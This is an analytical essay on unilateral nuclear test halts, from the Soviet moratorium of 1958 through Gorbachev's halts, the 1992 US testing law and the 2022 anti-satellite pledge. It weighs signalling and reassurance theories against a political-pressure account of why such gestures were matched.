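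Under its own condition, the Soviet Union could have resumed testing when the United States began its Pacific series on 28 April. But Khrushchev waited five more months, until his own weapons were ready. For most of that time, Soviet laboratories probably had no large series to test.

Khrushchev's timing is more awkward for Moscow, because he claimed his release after Washington had offered to stop testing. A leader who wanted a general halt above all might have waited until 31 October, and Sakharov thought the Soviet Union could safely wait. But waiting would have meant more than seven months without Soviet tests while the United States completed two series and Britain finished its own. Khrushchev would have had to accept that loss in exchange for a conditional American promise to stop for one year.

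His refusal is therefore weak evidence that the March halt was a fraud. It is better evidence of how little he would sacrifice for a halt. He would give up some weeks of testing to start a campaign, but not a whole series of missile warheads to make it succeed.

Differences in testing schedules made both the Soviet return to testing and the later joint halt likely. The United States answered the Soviet halt by promising to stop after its next tests, and by then the Soviet Union was due for another series. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could all stop in November because each had just tested the devices it most wanted to test.

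### What Moscow paid in world opinion

Khrushchev's bet on foreign opinion seems to have gone fairly well. Yasui told him that "we well understand the position of the Soviet government", and recalled without prompting that Gromyko had stated the condition in March. Yasui was a guest replying politely to his host, so his answer is little evidence of what the Japanese public thought, but it shows how a campaigner could keep blaming Washington and London after Moscow announced new tests.

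The UN General Assembly's proceedings offer broader evidence. The resolution against testing during the talks addressed all the negotiating parties and did not single out the Soviet Union. Delegates also continued to press the West. Tarabanov of Bulgaria said that several delegations had called the proposed one-year suspension absurdly short, and that American representatives then began to talk of two years. As a Soviet ally he had reason to exaggerate, but his listeners had just heard the debate he was describing.

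Since April Moscow had been able to say that it alone had stopped testing, but from 31 October the United States and Britain could say that they had stopped while the Soviet Union had not. The Soviet bloc's delegates said they voted against the American resolution because it did not demand an immediate, unconditional and permanent end to testing. This was consistent with their earlier position, but it was hard for the Soviet government to defend because it had exploded a bomb the day before.

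The Soviet Union probably lost little goodwill abroad by resuming tests, because it had said in advance that it would be free to do so if the West kept testing, and the West had. Governments that disliked all testing saw three countries rushing to finish their tests and had little reason to condemn only one.

### A halt without a treaty

After 3 November none of the three countries tested, each refraining while the others did the same. They had signed no agreement, no inspectors were in place, and they still disagreed about how long the suspension should last. The Soviet Union had rejected a one-year halt, and the United States had rejected an unconditional permanent one.

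On 28 August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Tests*. The decree of March 1958 had set the same condition, but this time the Western powers were not about to start a series of tests.

Weapons work continued during the halt. Khalturin and colleagues write that the Soviet Union used these years to build a test area on Novaya Zemlya for bombs of around 100 megatons. CNA mentions extremely low-yield nuclear tests that violated at least the spirit of the moratorium.

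The suspension lasted nearly three years. Moscow announced on 30 August 1961 that it would test again, and it resumed in September.

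## Theories of when a unilateral gesture works, from 1962 to the present

In 1962, the year after the joint suspension collapsed, the American psychologist Charles Osgood published *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, which explained how one side could use unilateral gestures to slow an arms race. Political scientists and psychologists have since offered other explanations of why such gestures succeed or fail. Most focus on whether a gesture persuades the rival that the sender means well. The Soviet halt of 1958 does not fit these explanations well, because it persuaded hardly anyone in Washington of Soviet goodwill, yet the United States still offered to stop testing.

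### Osgood's arms race in reverse

Osgood thought that in an arms race, each side's preparations frightened the other into making more. To reverse this, he proposed that one government take a small conciliatory step without waiting for an agreement, invite its rival to respond, and take larger steps if the rival did. He called this graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT.

He was not proposing that one side disarm. The sender would keep enough nuclear and conventional forces to deter an attack, so it could survive if the rival took advantage of a step. He also wanted the steps to vary in kind and place, so that the sender would not become steadily weaker in one area. His main rules for getting a response can be compared with what Moscow did in 1958:

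| Osgood's rule | The Soviet halt |
|---|---|
| Announce the step before taking it | Moscow announced the halt after its last test |
| Invite the rival to respond in kind | It wrote to governments and parliaments |
| Choose a step the rival can check | Foreign instruments could detect all but small tests |
| Carry it out whatever the rival has promised | Moscow reserved the right to resume if the West tested |
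| Continue for some time without an answer | It resumed after six months |

*Unilateral Initiatives, a Strategy in Search of a Theory* (1965) describes a similar approach, in which a state should urge its rival to match its step without insisting on it. Moscow, however, made its halt conditional on the other side stopping too.

Osgood's rule about persistence makes practical sense because governments are slow to change policy. Eisenhower took almost five months to answer the Soviet halt with an offer. If Khrushchev had used his right to resume testing when the American series opened on 28 April, Dulles would have lost much of his case that the United States looked worse than the Soviet Union.

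Eisenhower came closer to following this rule than Khrushchev did, because he kept American tests suspended in November despite the last two Soviet explosions.

The events of 1958 therefore look somewhat like Osgood's plan. But he expected a rival to respond because it had become less afraid, and American officials did not report feeling less afraid of the Soviet Union that summer. More recently, Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* proposes his plan as an alternative to military escalation in Ukraine.

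### Gestures that are cheap to fake

Osgood wanted the sender to be sincere, but a rival has to work out whether the sender is. The political scientist Robert Jervis addressed this problem in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) by distinguishing signals, which a dishonest government can send as easily as an honest one, from indices, which observers trust because they think the sender cannot easily manipulate them. A promise not to attack is a signal, while the number of troops near a border is closer to an index, though a government can sometimes manipulate that too.

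The Soviet announcement of 31 March was a signal. The absence of Soviet tests afterwards looked like an index, since other countries could observe it, but it revealed very little in the first months because they fell in an ordinary gap between test series.

Later theorists asked how a government could make its gesture more convincing. They borrowed an idea from the economist Michael Spence, who argued in 1973 that a qualification can show an employer that an applicant is able if less able people find it harder to obtain. By the same reasoning, a gesture is evidence of sincerity if an insincere government would lose too much by copying it. Political scientists call such a gesture a costly signal.

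*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the time, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that people at home will punish them for breaking. Fearon was writing about any attempt to communicate a country's interests, including threats, but the distinction also applies to promises of restraint.

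The Soviet Union sank almost no costs on 31 March, since it was not about to hold any tests. It did not tie its hands very tightly either, because Soviet voters could not remove Khrushchev and the decree specified in advance when he would be free to resume. The audience that might punish him was mostly abroad, and in September he judged, with some reason, that it would blame the West.

The American offer of 22 August bound the United States more than the March halt bound the Soviet Union, even though Eisenhower attached more conditions. Stassen, Gruenther and Macmillan had warned that the United States would find it hard to resume testing once it had stopped. By Fearon's reasoning, this should have made the offer more credible to Moscow. But Khrushchev dismissed a one-year suspension as meaningless, perhaps because he was about to resume testing and needed a justification.

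A test halt also has a cost that neither of Fearon's categories describes well, because it grows with every month that the laboratories leave finished devices untested. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls costs that a government incurs over time "installment costs". In Quek's experiments, high installment costs could make a signal more credible, as sunk costs and tied hands could. The Soviet halt might have become convincing in this way if it had lasted a full year, but Khrushchev ended it when these costs were starting to become high.

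### How far belief should move

A simple calculation shows why it matters how much a government gives up by making a gesture. Suppose American officials thought there was a 20 per cent chance that Moscow was sincere, meaning that it would keep to a lasting halt if both sides accepted one. Of 100 governments in Moscow's position, they would then expect 20 to be sincere and 80 not to be.

If 20 of 100 governments are sincere and all 100 would announce a halt, the chance that a government announcing one is sincere remains 20 per cent. If every sincere government would announce a halt but only a quarter of the insincere ones would, 20 of the 40 governments announcing one are sincere. An observer's estimate of the chance that such a government is sincere should then rise from 20 to 50 per cent.

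If every sincere sender and a share *q* of insincere senders would make the gesture, an observer who sees it should revise the probability that the sender is sincere from *p* to *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

| Share of insincere governments that would announce a halt | Belief after the announcement |
|---|---|
| All | 20% |
| Four-fifths | 24% |
| Half | 33% |
| One-quarter | 50% |
| One in twenty | 83% |

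These percentages are invented, but the Soviet halt clearly belonged near the top of the table in April 1958. Even an insincere government had good reason to announce a halt between its test series, so the announcement gave Eisenhower almost no evidence about Soviet intentions. By 22 August the halt had probably begun to delay Soviet tests, but only by a few weeks, so his belief that the Soviets were sincere should have risen only slightly.

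Making a gesture riskier may do little to make it more convincing, because the risk can deter sincere governments too. Suppose 20 of 100 governments are sincere, and a step is so risky that only half of the sincere governments and a quarter of the insincere ones would take it. Then 30 governments take it, of which 10 are sincere, so seeing a government take the step raises the estimated chance that it is sincere from 20 per cent to only 33 per cent. The sender needs a step that a sincere government would be much more willing to take than an insincere one.

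In 2000 the political scientist Andrew Kydd proposed a theory of reassurance. In his model, two governments that both prefer to cooperate can reassure each other if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. A trustworthy government can then choose a step large enough to deter untrustworthy governments from copying it, but not so large that it is afraid to take it. Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's policies at the end of the Cold War.

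Sakharov's proposal to go a full year without tests was a gesture of this kind. It would have delayed important missile warheads, and a government interested only in publicity would probably have refused to accept that delay. But a sincere government might also have refused if it feared falling behind. Khrushchev's decision to test is therefore some evidence against his sincerity, though not proof of bad faith.

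Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments. Participants cooperated significantly less often than it predicted, and reassurance depended heavily on their initial trust. This is discouraging for rivals such as the United States and the Soviet Union, which had little trust and would have needed reassurance most.

### Discounting a rival's proposal

The calculation assumes that people judge a gesture by its contents and by what the side making it gives up. Experiments by the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues suggest that people also value a proposal less because of who made it. Ross calls this effect reactive devaluation (*Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, 1995).

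In an early experiment, Ross's collaborator Constance Stillinger and others asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for both superpowers to make drastic cuts in nuclear weapons. The researchers varied only the supposed author:

| Supposed author | Respondents who thought the plan favoured the United States or was even-handed |
|---|---|
| President Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
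| Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Attributing the plan to Gorbachev instead of the analysts reduced its rating by 36 percentage points. This drop need not be entirely bias, because a rival's support for a plan is some reason to suspect that it serves the rival, especially for a pedestrian with no other way to judge it.

In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002), Maoz, Ward and colleagues found the same pattern in an active conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish hawks, but not doves, thought a proposal attributed to Israel's own dovish government was relatively bad for their people.

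In 1958 McCloy and Dulles both wanted to avoid seeming to follow Moscow, and McCloy also worried about losing bargaining power over Germany. In August Eisenhower presented his offer as a response to the scientists in Geneva, which made it easier to accept for officials who would have disliked following Khrushchev.

But discounting explains only part of the American resistance. Strauss, Quarles and Twining also opposed Dulles's draft of 24 March, which proposed an American test halt, because they objected to stopping tests no matter who suggested it.

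### Leaders who risk their own position

A gesture can do a government serious harm without hurting its leader. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, argues that officials notice this difference. A leader who can pass the consequences of failure on to the population is not very convincing. A rival is more likely to believe that a gesture is genuine if it angers the army, the arms industry or the leader's powerful colleagues, because the leader then has more at stake personally.

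Bowen also criticises the theory of costly signals for being hard to disprove. If a rival ignores a costly gesture, a defender of the theory can always say that it was not costly enough. Bowen's alternative has a similar weakness. It requires a leader to take a visible political risk without looking so weak that the rival expects a coup. Unless researchers define both limits beforehand, they can explain almost any failure by saying that the leader was too secure or too vulnerable.

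Bowen tested the argument on nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States. In the case chapters, Bowen finds that American officials believed five of them: the troop cuts of 1960 and 1988, the two rounds of strategic arms talks known as SALT, and the Helsinki Accords of 1975 on European security. They did not believe the disarmament proposal of May 1955, the treaty that ended the occupation of Austria that year, the troop cuts of 1956, or a 1972 agreement on principles for relations between the superpowers.

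This evidence has problems. Bowen's appendix, which lists a wider set of cases, reverses the chapters' verdicts on three of them, labeling the Austrian treaty a success and the 1960 troop cuts and SALT II failures. The political risk in each case is also open to interpretation. In 1956, when Stassen doubted that the Soviet army would accept a cut of a million men, Khrushchev replied that the government "would handle its generals". Bowen takes this as evidence that Khrushchev was willing to face opposition, but Stassen could equally have concluded that the generals were no threat to Khrushchev.

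The test halt of March 1958 fits Bowen's argument fairly well, although Bowen does not study it and the appendix does not include it. Khrushchev had already defeated his main rivals, and if any marshals or weapons designers objected to the halt, Americans could not see it. Washington had no reason to think that Khrushchev was risking his position, and it did not believe him.

But Bowen explains only whether officials believe a gesture is genuine, and treats their response as a separate stage. They may believe it and still do nothing. In 1958, by contrast, American officials responded to the Soviet test halt even though they did not believe it was genuine.

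### When the rival does not want agreement

Sometimes a gesture fails because the other side does not want an agreement, even if it believes the gesture is sincere. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, examined the 1955 talks, in which the two sides had come close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty by May. Evangelista concluded from declassified American documents that the United States did not want an agreement at the time. One of these was a memorandum that the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, sent Eisenhower that June. The government refused to release much of it in 1982 and released the full text only in 1989.

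Evangelista expressed the difference in terms of two standard games. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, each side would rather have mutual restraint than a continued race, but is tempted to let the other side stop alone. In Deadlock, a side prefers the race. Applied to nuclear testing, the preferences are:

| Order of preference | Prisoners' Dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Only the rival stops | Only the rival stops |
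| Second | Both stop | Both test |
| Third | Both test | Both stop |
| Worst | Only we stop | Only we stop |

Gestures such as Osgood's can help in a Prisoners' Dilemma, because each side wants mutual restraint and mainly fears being cheated. Tit-for-Tat, a strategy that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous, can also help. In it, a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. Neither works in Deadlock, where the United States would keep testing even if the Soviet halt were sincere, because its favourite outcome is to be the only side testing.

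Evangelista and Bowen explain the failure of May 1955 differently. Bowen thinks American officials disbelieved a genuine offer. If Evangelista is right, a more convincing offer would have failed too. Both explanations may be partly true, since people who do not want an agreement have a motive to find the other side insincere.

Evangelista also warned against treating a country as having a single set of preferences. In 1958 Quarles and the Joint Chiefs broadly had Deadlock preferences, while Killian's committee preferred that both sides stop after Hardtack. American policy depended on which group Eisenhower listened to, and that changed during the year. CNA suggests that even Stassen's resignation helped, because officials such as Dulles could now consider a suspension without associating themselves with an unpopular colleague.

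Dulles's preferences fit neither game. From April to August the Soviet Union had stopped testing and the United States had not, which should have been Washington's best outcome in both games. Dulles thought it was intolerable, because the United States was losing the support of other countries by continuing to test after the Soviet halt.

### Pressure without belief

This suggests a simpler account of matching, in which a government stops testing when the political damage from continuing outweighs the value of further tests, whether or not it believes the rival is sincere.

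Both quantities can change within months. The following numbers are invented, in arbitrary units, to show how the Soviet halt and the American test schedule could have worked together:

| Situation in 1958 | Political cost of continuing | Value of further tests | American choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, before Hardtack | 6 | 10 | Test |
| Late August, after Hardtack | 7 | 4 | Stop |
| Late August, if Moscow had not stopped | 3 | 4 | Test |

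A gesture can therefore fail at first and succeed later, even if the sender does nothing more to prove its sincerity. Timing also has opposite effects in the two accounts. Moscow's halt was a poor signal of its intentions because it came just after a Soviet test series, but it did Washington more political damage because it came just before an American one.

A unilateral gesture can work even when third parties doubt the sender's goodwill. Some American newspapers called the Soviet halt propaganda but still blamed Washington.

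Pressure has limits, as Eisenhower found in July 1955, when he publicly proposed that each superpower let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Soviet Union definitively rejected this "Open Skies" plan two weeks later. CNA points out that the United States had much more to gain, because the locations of its main military sites were already well known and those of Soviet sites were not. Soviet leaders accepted some embarrassment to keep that secrecy.

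Belief can still matter indirectly, because a government that expects its rival to cheat will place a higher value on its own tests. Eisenhower reduced this problem by promising to halt tests for only a year at a time and making the promise lapse if the Soviet Union resumed testing. He could then stop without trusting Khrushchev very much.

### Which account fits 1958 better

The timing of American decisions suggests that belief in Soviet sincerity was not decisive. In January 1958 Stassen quoted Ambassador Thompson's view that Moscow genuinely wanted a first agreement, but Eisenhower kept the old disarmament package. In August he offered to suspend testing, although few of his advisers trusted Moscow any more than before.

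Participants in the deciding meeting on 18 August also weighed advantages and disadvantages. According to CNA, Quarles said that a suspension would be a military disadvantage unless the political advantages outweighed it. This is almost exactly the comparison in the pressure account. Eisenhower said that some opponents were considering only military or technical matters and not "the question of world political position". He then approved a slightly revised version of the State Department's proposal.

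The two accounts differ most clearly over what should have happened in the autumn. Khrushchev resumed testing, which gave Washington a reason to doubt his sincerity. If the American suspension had depended on believing him, this should have made it less likely. Eisenhower suspended tests anyway. His laboratories had little need to test again soon, and an immediate return to testing would have let Moscow blame him for ruining the talks.

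The end of the suspension in 1961 provides another case for checking these theories. By then Washington valued testing more. In May, Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff wrote that the military case rested mainly on the growing risk of secret Soviet tests. In June, after a hostile meeting with Khrushchev in Vienna, President Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the talks so that the Soviets "would seem to be responsible". The United States still did not test until 15 September, two weeks after the first new Soviet explosion.

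This is what one would expect if fear of blame had been holding Washington back, though the Soviet tests also made American ones seem more urgent. American intelligence analysts reasoned about Moscow in the same way. In April 1961 they concluded that the Soviet Union had probably not tested in secret, because it would have feared political pressure from third parties if it were exposed.

One important objection to the pressure account comes from Killian's belief that a halt would preserve an American lead. If he was right, further testing by both sides had little or negative value for the United States, and even slight pressure would have been enough to stop it. CNA is inconsistent on this point, saying in one place that American experts had no consensus about who would benefit and in another that the United States stood to gain more. Since the military value of testing was in dispute, nobody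 can say how much political pressure was needed to outweigh it.

The other objection concerns cheating. For CNA, arguably the most important point is that Washington agreed to the suspension when the best evidence suggested that a ban would be easy to monitor. This overstates American confidence, since both Bethe's group and the Geneva experts had expected some underground events to remain unidentified. But officials did overestimate in August what they could detect. Because their confidence was in the instruments, it did not require a better opinion of Khrushchev.

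The pressure account therefore explains the American decision to stop testing better than theories of reassurance do, but it explains much less about why the two sides failed to turn the suspension into a treaty. A comprehensive ban would have lasted indefinitely and covered small underground tests, so each side needed either to trust the other or to have an inspection system that made trust unnecessary. At Vienna, Khrushchev would accept no more than three inspections a year, and Kennedy did not trust him enough to agree to that limit.

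## Later unilateral halts that were and were not matched, 1985 to 2026

Later halts are a fairer test of whether pressure matters more than belief, because an explanation drawn from the events of 1958 will naturally fit those events. The Soviet Union unilaterally stopped nuclear tests in 1985, but President Ronald Reagan refused to match the halt. It made another unilateral halt in 1991, and Congress forced President George H. W. Bush to match that one in 1992. In 2022 the United States renounced one kind of anti-satellite test, but Russia and China rejected the pledge.

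### Gorbachev's halt of 1985

In April 1985, a month after Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader, Moscow offered to stop testing on 6 August if the United States did too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. Washington declined, and in July Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing for five months anyway. Bulganin and Khrushchev had also proposed a joint halt in 1957 before announcing a unilateral one in 1958.

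Gorbachev's halt began on the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. *The Nuclear Test Resolution*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, complained that he wanted to embarrass the United States and had first completed the year's Soviet tests.

The complaint about timing grew weaker as the halt went on. Gorbachev extended it several times while the United States continued to test, and the Soviet Union did not test again until 26 February 1987. At its early 1980s rate of more than twenty tests a year, it gave up around thirty tests, whereas Khrushchev's halt had delayed a test series by nine weeks at most.

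Time reported that Gorbachev also promised Reagan, in a letter of 5 December 1985, to admit American inspectors to resolve questions about cheating if the United States joined the halt. In the summer of 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismographs roughly 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. A few stations were not enough to verify a permanent ban, but Soviet governments had resisted foreign instruments on their territory for decades.

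The halt seems to have caused Gorbachev some trouble at home. An analysis by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, in the Reagan Library's *USSR* file on his speeches, collected hints of unease in the Soviet military. Nikolay Chervov, a General Staff spokesman, said that the side that stops testing "falls significantly behind". The commentator Aleksandr Bovin told Soviet television viewers that he was "not very sure that our military comrades are happy about it". On 19 August 1986, the day after Gorbachev announced another extension, party leaders summoned media and propaganda officials to the Central Committee to tell them how to present it. Soviet spokesmen had a motive to stress their sacrifice to foreigners, but Gorbachev also went on television twice to assure the Soviet public that the halt would not endanger the country.

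### Why Reagan kept testing

By the standards of costly signalling, Gorbachev's halt should have been much more convincing than Khrushchev's. Reagan's reasons for refusing to match it had little to do with its sincerity. In August 1985 he said the United States lagged in perfecting sophisticated weapons and would join a permanent ban only after it could match Moscow militarily, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*.

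In a fuller statement on 19 December, the White House said that testing would be necessary as long as the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack (Reagan Library, 1985). It described a comprehensive ban as a long-term objective, to follow deep arms cuts, better verification and a more even balance of conventional forces. Reagan had invited Soviet experts to measure an American explosion in Nevada, but the White House called this "quite separate" from a moratorium. Gorbachev's offer of inspectors two weeks earlier therefore could not have brought the United States into the halt.

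Reagan also wanted to protect his Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences. One of its projects, an X-ray laser, would have drawn its power from a nuclear explosion. Papers Past's *Geneva Summit*, a report from Moscow that August, described the halt as a tactical strike against the programme.

The memory of 1958 made matters worse for Gorbachev. In a radio address, Reagan (1986) recalled that the United States had agreed to a moratorium and that three years later the Soviets had "unilaterally smashed" it with tests they had prepared in secret. He left out that Eisenhower had announced in December 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing. But the Soviet Union had resumed first, in 1961, and Reagan could use this against any later promise not backed by a treaty.

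The Reagan administration wanted new warheads, so its main objection to a halt would have remained even if it had trusted Gorbachev completely. Evangelista called these preferences Deadlock. Reagan also had less to fear from his allies than Eisenhower had, because Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain wanted to test a new warhead in Nevada and France was still testing in the Pacific.

### What Gorbachev gained

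In August 1986 Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, told his colleagues that the halt was the centrepiece of a propaganda offensive. He wrote in *Note From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff* that it was probably beginning to pay off "in Congress and with the Allies" and was "making inroads in world opinion". Matlock is a better witness than the Soviet press because he was privately admitting an opponent's success. He advised a brief reply that challenged Moscow to improve verification and stop fighting in Afghanistan. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, added "Moratorium on unrealistic proposals" by hand.

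The leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania appealed to both powers to end testing, which the nonaligned governments of 1958 had also wanted.

Congress came closer to changing American policy. Early in 1986 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 148 for a non-binding resolution urging talks on a comprehensive test ban, the Los Angeles Times' *The House* reported. On 8 August it voted 234 to 155 to amend a defence bill to stop American tests above one kiloton for a year, provided the Soviet Union did the same and accepted better verification, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 99th Congress*.

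House leaders dropped the amendment in October to avoid weakening Reagan before he met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. In return, Reagan promised to seek Senate approval of two 1970s treaties that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons.

In May 1987, three months after Soviet tests resumed, the House voted 234 to 187 for another one-kiloton limit, again on condition that the Soviet Union observed it, according to Voteview. The same number had voted in favour the year before, so Congress still contained a large group willing to match another Soviet halt.

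### The halt of 1991 and the American law of 1992

Gorbachev announced another one-year halt on 5 October 1991. He gave up much less this time, because the Soviet Union had not tested for almost a year. Protests in Kazakhstan had disrupted work at Semipalatinsk, and the republic's president had closed the site in August, leaving only the Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. After the Soviet Union broke up that December, Boris Yeltsin's Russian government continued the halt.

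The halt was part of a larger exchange of unilateral steps. A week earlier Bush had promised to withdraw and destroy thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev promised similar cuts in reply. Thomas DiNanno (2026), the American under secretary of state for arms control, complained in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* that Russia had not carried out its share and had instead modernised and expanded these forces. He was arguing for a new treaty and had reason to stress the failure. But neither president had provided for inspections, so a rival could promise similar cuts without fully carrying them out.

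Bush did not match the test halt. His administration still wanted to test warheads to keep them safe and reliable. Congress passed a provision that stopped American testing for nine months from October 1992, allowed up to 15 further tests, and banned testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. Bush objected to it, but it was part of a spending bill that also paid for a particle accelerator in Texas, his home state, and he signed the bill a month before the presidential election.

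The United States held its last test on 23 September 1992. Bill Clinton, who became president in January 1993, extended the halt that July and never carried out any of the permitted tests, even after China tested in October.

The weapons laboratories lost less from the testing halt of the 1990s than they would have from one in 1958. Clinton issued two directives on testing in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), and the laboratories moved to the government's "science-based stockpile stewardship". They study existing warheads with computers and with experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Sakharov had recommended much the same approach to Kurchatov in 1958.

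Congress had been ready since 1986 to match a Soviet halt, and Moscow had again met the main condition. The collapse of the Soviet Union also made new American warheads much less urgent, and France suspended its tests in April 1992. The Soviet halt gave supporters of the law a strong argument, but they might have won without it.

### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

Congress had already matched a Soviet promise, made in 1983, not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space. On 13 August 1986 the House voted 222 to 197 to prohibit American anti-satellite tests in space as long as the Soviets continued their moratorium, according to Voteview's *99th Congress* record. Reagan protested that the Soviet Union already had such a weapon in service. Representative George Brown and others replied that it was crude and that new tests would let the Soviets improve it, as the Los Angeles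 Times' *House Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests* reported.

In April 2022 the United States acted first, when Vice President Kamala Harris promised that the country would not conduct destructive tests of missiles fired directly at satellites. Five months earlier Russia had blown up one of its own satellites, producing more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The United States had last destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2008.

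Washington gave up very little with the pledge. It kept interceptors that could reach satellites in low orbits and remained free to develop other weapons, such as jammers and lasers. Compliance was easy to check because radars and telescopes in many countries can track the debris from a destructive test.

Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea made similar promises within months, and by the end of 2023 more than thirty countries had done so. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the commitment. Russia and China, which voted against, and India, which abstained, were the only other countries that had destroyed a satellite with a missile.

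Russia and China objected that the United States was giving up tests it no longer needed while keeping its weapons. They wanted a treaty against placing weapons in space and had first drafted one in 2008. Washington replied that their draft had no means of verification and did not cover ground-launched missiles, which both Russia and China had tested. Both criticisms were fair. Like Washington in 1957, Moscow and Beijing insisted on a wider agreement before they would stop testing.

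Neither country carried out another destructive missile test in the three years after the pledge. This is weak evidence that the pledge restrained them, because debris also threatens their own satellites and years had often passed between such tests before.

The promise did not stop competition in other space weapons. DiNanno said in February 2026 that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon that it could place in orbit. That September the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, announced that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" (nuclear-news, *Trump administration announces it has placed weapons in orbit*, 2026).

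### Comparing the four cases

| Halt | Timing | Cost to the sender | Means of checking | Main audience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tests, 1958 | Just after a Soviet series and before an American one | A delay of some weeks | Foreign instruments, poor for small underground tests | American allies and nonaligned countries | The United States stopped seven months later |
| Soviet tests, 1985–87 | After the Soviet tests for the year | Around thirty tests | Foreign instruments and American seismographs in Kazakhstan | Congress and Western Europe | Reagan refused |
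| Soviet tests, 1991 | Almost a year after the last Soviet test | Little | Foreign instruments | Congress | An American law imposed a halt a year later |
| American anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Fourteen years after the last American interception | Very little | Tracking of debris | Other countries that use satellites | Many countries joined, but not Russia, China or India |

The United States matched the Soviet halts of 1958 and 1991, which required little sacrifice, but not Gorbachev's first halt, which required the most and came with the best offers of inspection. If persuading the rival had mattered most, that halt should have had the best chance of being matched.

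How much the rival still needed to test fits the outcomes better. Eisenhower had just finished the Hardtack test series, and by 1992 the United States had few new warheads to develop, whereas Reagan had a large modernisation programme under way.

The audience's power over the rival mattered too. Dulles feared losing allies and could influence the president. Congress could write a halt into law, and it did so in 1992 despite Bush's opposition, though it had given way to Reagan in 1986. The 155 governments that voted for the anti-satellite resolution had no comparable power over Moscow or Beijing.

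Four cases cannot show which of these differences was decisive. Where the United States needed tests less, the people who wanted a halt were also more powerful, so the two explanations predict the same results. The cases also influenced one another. Reagan cited the collapse of the first moratorium, and the 1992 law built on votes Congress had taken in 1986 and 1987. Finally, these cases are famous, and governments have probably made other unilateral gestures that drew no response and that few people remember.

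### Nuclear testing since October 2025

The halts of the early 1990s led to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty has not entered into force because 44 specific countries must ratify it and nine have not, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Only North Korea has openly tested this century, most recently in September 2017. Spaulding (2026), in *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*, calculated that on 14 January 2026 the world had gone longer without a nuclear explosion than at any time since the first one in 1945.

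On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump wrote that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. Four days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the tests would not include nuclear explosions. The Altoona Mirror's *Putin tells officials to submit plans for resuming nuclear tests* (2025) reported that President Vladimir Putin had ordered Russian officials to prepare proposals for resuming tests but had repeated that Russia would test only if the United States did so first. The Soviet government had attached the same condition to its 1958 and 1959 promises not to test.

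Trump's announcement left the United States isolated at the United Nations. In November, 168 countries voted for a resolution supporting the treaty and only the United States voted against it, according to IPS's *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2025).

DiNanno said in February 2026 that "equal basis" referred to secret Russian and Chinese tests. He accused China of conducting one on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields of hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests.

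Independent seismologists could not settle the matter. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reports that the treaty organisation's network recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. The organisation's director said the network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, and that these events were far below that level. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Decoupling in rock can reduce an explosion's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 300-ton test might look like one of 8 to 15 tons. Even so, the network is far more sensitive than the one scientists designed in Geneva in 1958.

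American officials have continued to defend preparations for explosive tests. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw argued that suspected Chinese testing justified them. *Захарова* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet RT, reported that on 24 September the Russian Foreign Ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium, which it said Russia was still observing. On 30 September the NNSA, the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests (NNSA, 2026).

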